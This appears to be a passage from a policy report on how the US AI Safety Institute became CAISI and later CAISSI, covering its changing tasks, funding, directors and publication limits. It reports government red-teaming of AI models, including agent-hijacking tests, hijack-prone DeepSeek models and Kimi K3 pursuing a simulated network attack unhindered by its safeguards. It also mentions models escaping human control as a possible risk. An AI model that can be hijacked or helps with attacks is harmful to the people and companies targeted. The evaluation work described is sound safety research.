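The institute seems to have kept its staff through the March dismissals, and the administration renamed it three months later. On May 29, 2025, Axios reported that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. According to a source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the office would keep largely the same responsibilities, including its work with other countries.

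On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced AISI's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety." The headline of his statement, which still appears on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page, called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science." A week later, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency and work with the agency's other AI programs.

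### Old tasks and new ones

The office's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks. Its opening sentence is the one NIST used in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI," so the list probably dates from 2025 too.

| Task | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models | Under voluntary agreements, before and after release | Under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
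| Contact with industry | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Guidance | Voluntary, mostly on preventing misuse | Voluntary, mostly on security |
| Other agencies | Led a taskforce on national security risks | Coordinates testing methods and evaluations with them |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Compares them with American ones and looks for backdoors and foreign influence |
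| Work abroad | Cooperated with other countries' safety institutes | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and promotes US standards |

The testing changed little. AISI had already focused mainly on cyberattacks and weapons, and companies still took part voluntarily. The word "demonstrable" could exclude more speculative dangers, like a future model escaping human control, but the words "such as" before the list of risks give CAISI some discretion to consider unlisted ones.

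The institute gained two new tasks, work on foreign systems and opposing regulation abroad. The second is advocacy rather than measurement, so an office that assesses the dangers of AI models now also has to argue against some of the rules its findings might justify.

Safety was no longer a stated aim. The list also leaves out fairness and the labeling of AI-generated content, which NIST had already removed from its agreement with outside researchers in March.

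Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected to the planned layoffs in February. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name," according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson had a reason to stress continuity, because the group wanted Congress to give CAISI more resources and authority, which is easier to ask for if the office already has support from both parties.

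Paulo Carvao (2025) disagreed. In an opinion piece that Harvard Kennedy School excerpted, he argued that the "one-letter shift" from AISI to CAISI marked a turn away from reducing long-term risks and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Carson correctly predicted the staff's daily work, and Carvao was mostly right about why the government wanted the institute. By March 2026, CAISI had five official focus areas, which NIST (2026) presented to its advisers. The first was to support AI adoption throughout the US economy. Others were to help American AI spread abroad and to track competition with China. None of the five was to find out whether American models are dangerous, although several slides in the same presentation covered that work.

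### What CAISI tested

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, gave CAISI more to do. It recommended over 90 federal actions and named NIST in more than 25 of them. The plan called for up-to-date evaluations of national security risks, guidelines to help other agencies run their own tests, and security standards for AI data centers. It also called for research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, with the results published "as appropriate." Finally, it recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

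CAISI published its first major evaluation under the plan on September 30, 2025. Its staff compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standardized tests, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than the American ones and echoed inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* adds that they also did worse on cost.

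CAISI has published results favorable to DeepSeek, although its orders to promote American AI might make you suspicious when it finds that American AI is better. In spring 2026, NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, ahead of 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and called it the most capable Chinese model so far.

The V4 evaluation is also good evidence of technical skill. On SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used public test of software engineering, DeepSeek scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. One likely explanation for the wider gap is that developers tune their models for public tests, which they can't do with a test they have never seen. CAISI would have struggled to build PortBench if it had lost its specialists.

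CAISI also kept its access to the companies' models. According to NIST, the companies waived their terms of service so that CAISI's staff could try to break the models' safeguards. NIST seems to have counted three memoranda with frontier labs, which would match OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. CAISI also built a replica of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, to test whether attackers could hijack AI agents working in it. AISI had published the first of these experiments in January 2025, so the work continued through the change of government.

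It is harder to judge how well CAISI tested American models, because it shared those results with the companies in confidence. Its best-known public evaluations were of Chinese models.

### More work for the same money

The Trump administration proposed deep cuts to NIST for 2026, although MacKenzie noted that the same proposal kept funding for AI research. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for that year, the same ceiling AISI had in 2024, but the office now had more tasks and more capable models to test. The $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

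By 2026, politicians from both parties thought this was too little. On June 25, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

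The White House didn't seem opposed to more money for CAISI. In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). House Democrats had pressed Kratsios in January on whether staff losses would hurt the AI Action Plan (Government Executive, *Democrats question White House tech lead*, 2026).

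A unanimous committee vote is a big change from 2024, when Republican opposition helped kill the earlier bill in the Senate. But there is no sign that the full House had voted on the new bill by early December 2026. Obernolte was also drafting a wider AI bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would combine the center's legal status with limits on state AI laws. That could get the center written into law, or it could make its legal status depend on the much harder fight over state laws.

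Even if the bill passes, authorizing $20 million only permits Congress to spend it. Lawmakers would still have to provide the money each year.

### Three heads in four months

CAISI had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and removed him four days later. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic (Khanna 2026). He offered no proof, but the explanation is plausible. Earlier that year the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose."

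If Khanna was right, the damage goes beyond one appointment, because CAISI can't easily recruit experts if a past job at the wrong company can get them fired. The people who know most about frontier models tend to have worked at the few companies that make them.

Chris Fall took over that same month and resigned in July. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House pushed Fall out, but elsewhere it says he resigned.

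NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of CAISI as well. Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, had been running NIST for only three weeks. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI's successor still didn't have one on November 8, according to ABC News.

None of these changes was a layoff, and the staff kept testing models under all three. But the office depends on companies' goodwill, so it needs someone who can speak for it to them and within the government. Through the summer of 2026 it mostly had a caretaker, while the White House was deciding who should test the most dangerous models.

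### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave part of this work to the security agencies. Under the order, companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency would develop classified tests of what such models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models are powerful enough to qualify.

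CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so the order left it with at most a supporting role in the most sensitive cyber testing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director would both set the standard and decide which models met it, with no outside check.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. CAISI would probably continue to test models internally. Some officials complained that the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story.

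The best argument for the pause is that a public report on a model's hacking ability could also help criminals choose which model to use. The Journal linked the decision to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

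Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His objection was useful because he agreed with the administration about competition with China.

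The pause was either partial or brief. On July 17, CAISI published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model. Six days later, it released a joint report with the UK institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The testers told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated corporate network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own if someone gave it a way into their networks. But the simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would usually be harder.

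If officials had a general worry about revealing hacking abilities, it is hard to see why they would allow this report, which also gave average results for the strongest American models. Perhaps they exempted Chinese models or decided case by case.

Khanna's August complaint was narrower than Budd's and better supported. He wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI had measured propaganda directly in its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, as the administration had asked in its AI Action Plan. But NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 findings covers the model's abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship, and the Kimi K3 report covers only cyberattacks. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

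### A second name and a new reporting line

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By September 30 NIST had also applied the new term to its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The second renaming means much less than the first, because it followed an order to the whole executive branch and seems not to have changed the office's tasks.

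A change in who supervised the staff mattered more. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, around the time it went through two directors. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had informally asked CAISI officials to report to it. The accounts differ on how formal the arrangement was, and both rely on unnamed sources.

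Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize the center's work and change or suppress findings that the tech industry disliked. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both views have some merit. Kratsios had told Congress that the center needed more resources, and he would now be in a better position to ask for them. But Cairncross was among the officials who reportedly told the center to stop publishing. That order came months before the reported move, so the White House could already control what the center published while the center formally answered to Lutnick. The new arrangement would make that control easier to use.

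AISI was never independent in the way a court or central bank is, since it was always an office in a department run by the president's appointee. Its findings were protected mostly by custom and department policy, and the policy had weakened too. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, complained to Lutnick in October that the Commerce Department had removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August (Wyden, 2026). He was mainly worried about the census and named NIST only as one of several agencies at risk. The change is still relevant to a CAISI scientist, who could have cited those bans if an official wanted a result softened.

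The Associated Press also wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research," which is too broad. On October 16 CAISSI published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced models. On October 28 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center to measure how much models help novices with work that could be harmless or dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale announced the results.

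On November 24, CAISSI followed with draft guidance on measuring this kind of help, which specialists call uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

Guidance like this helps others run better tests, but it doesn't show the public what any particular model can do. CAISI does not appear to have resumed publishing its own evaluations of individual models. As of December 5, 2026, the newest evaluation NIST listed was still the July report on Kimi K3.
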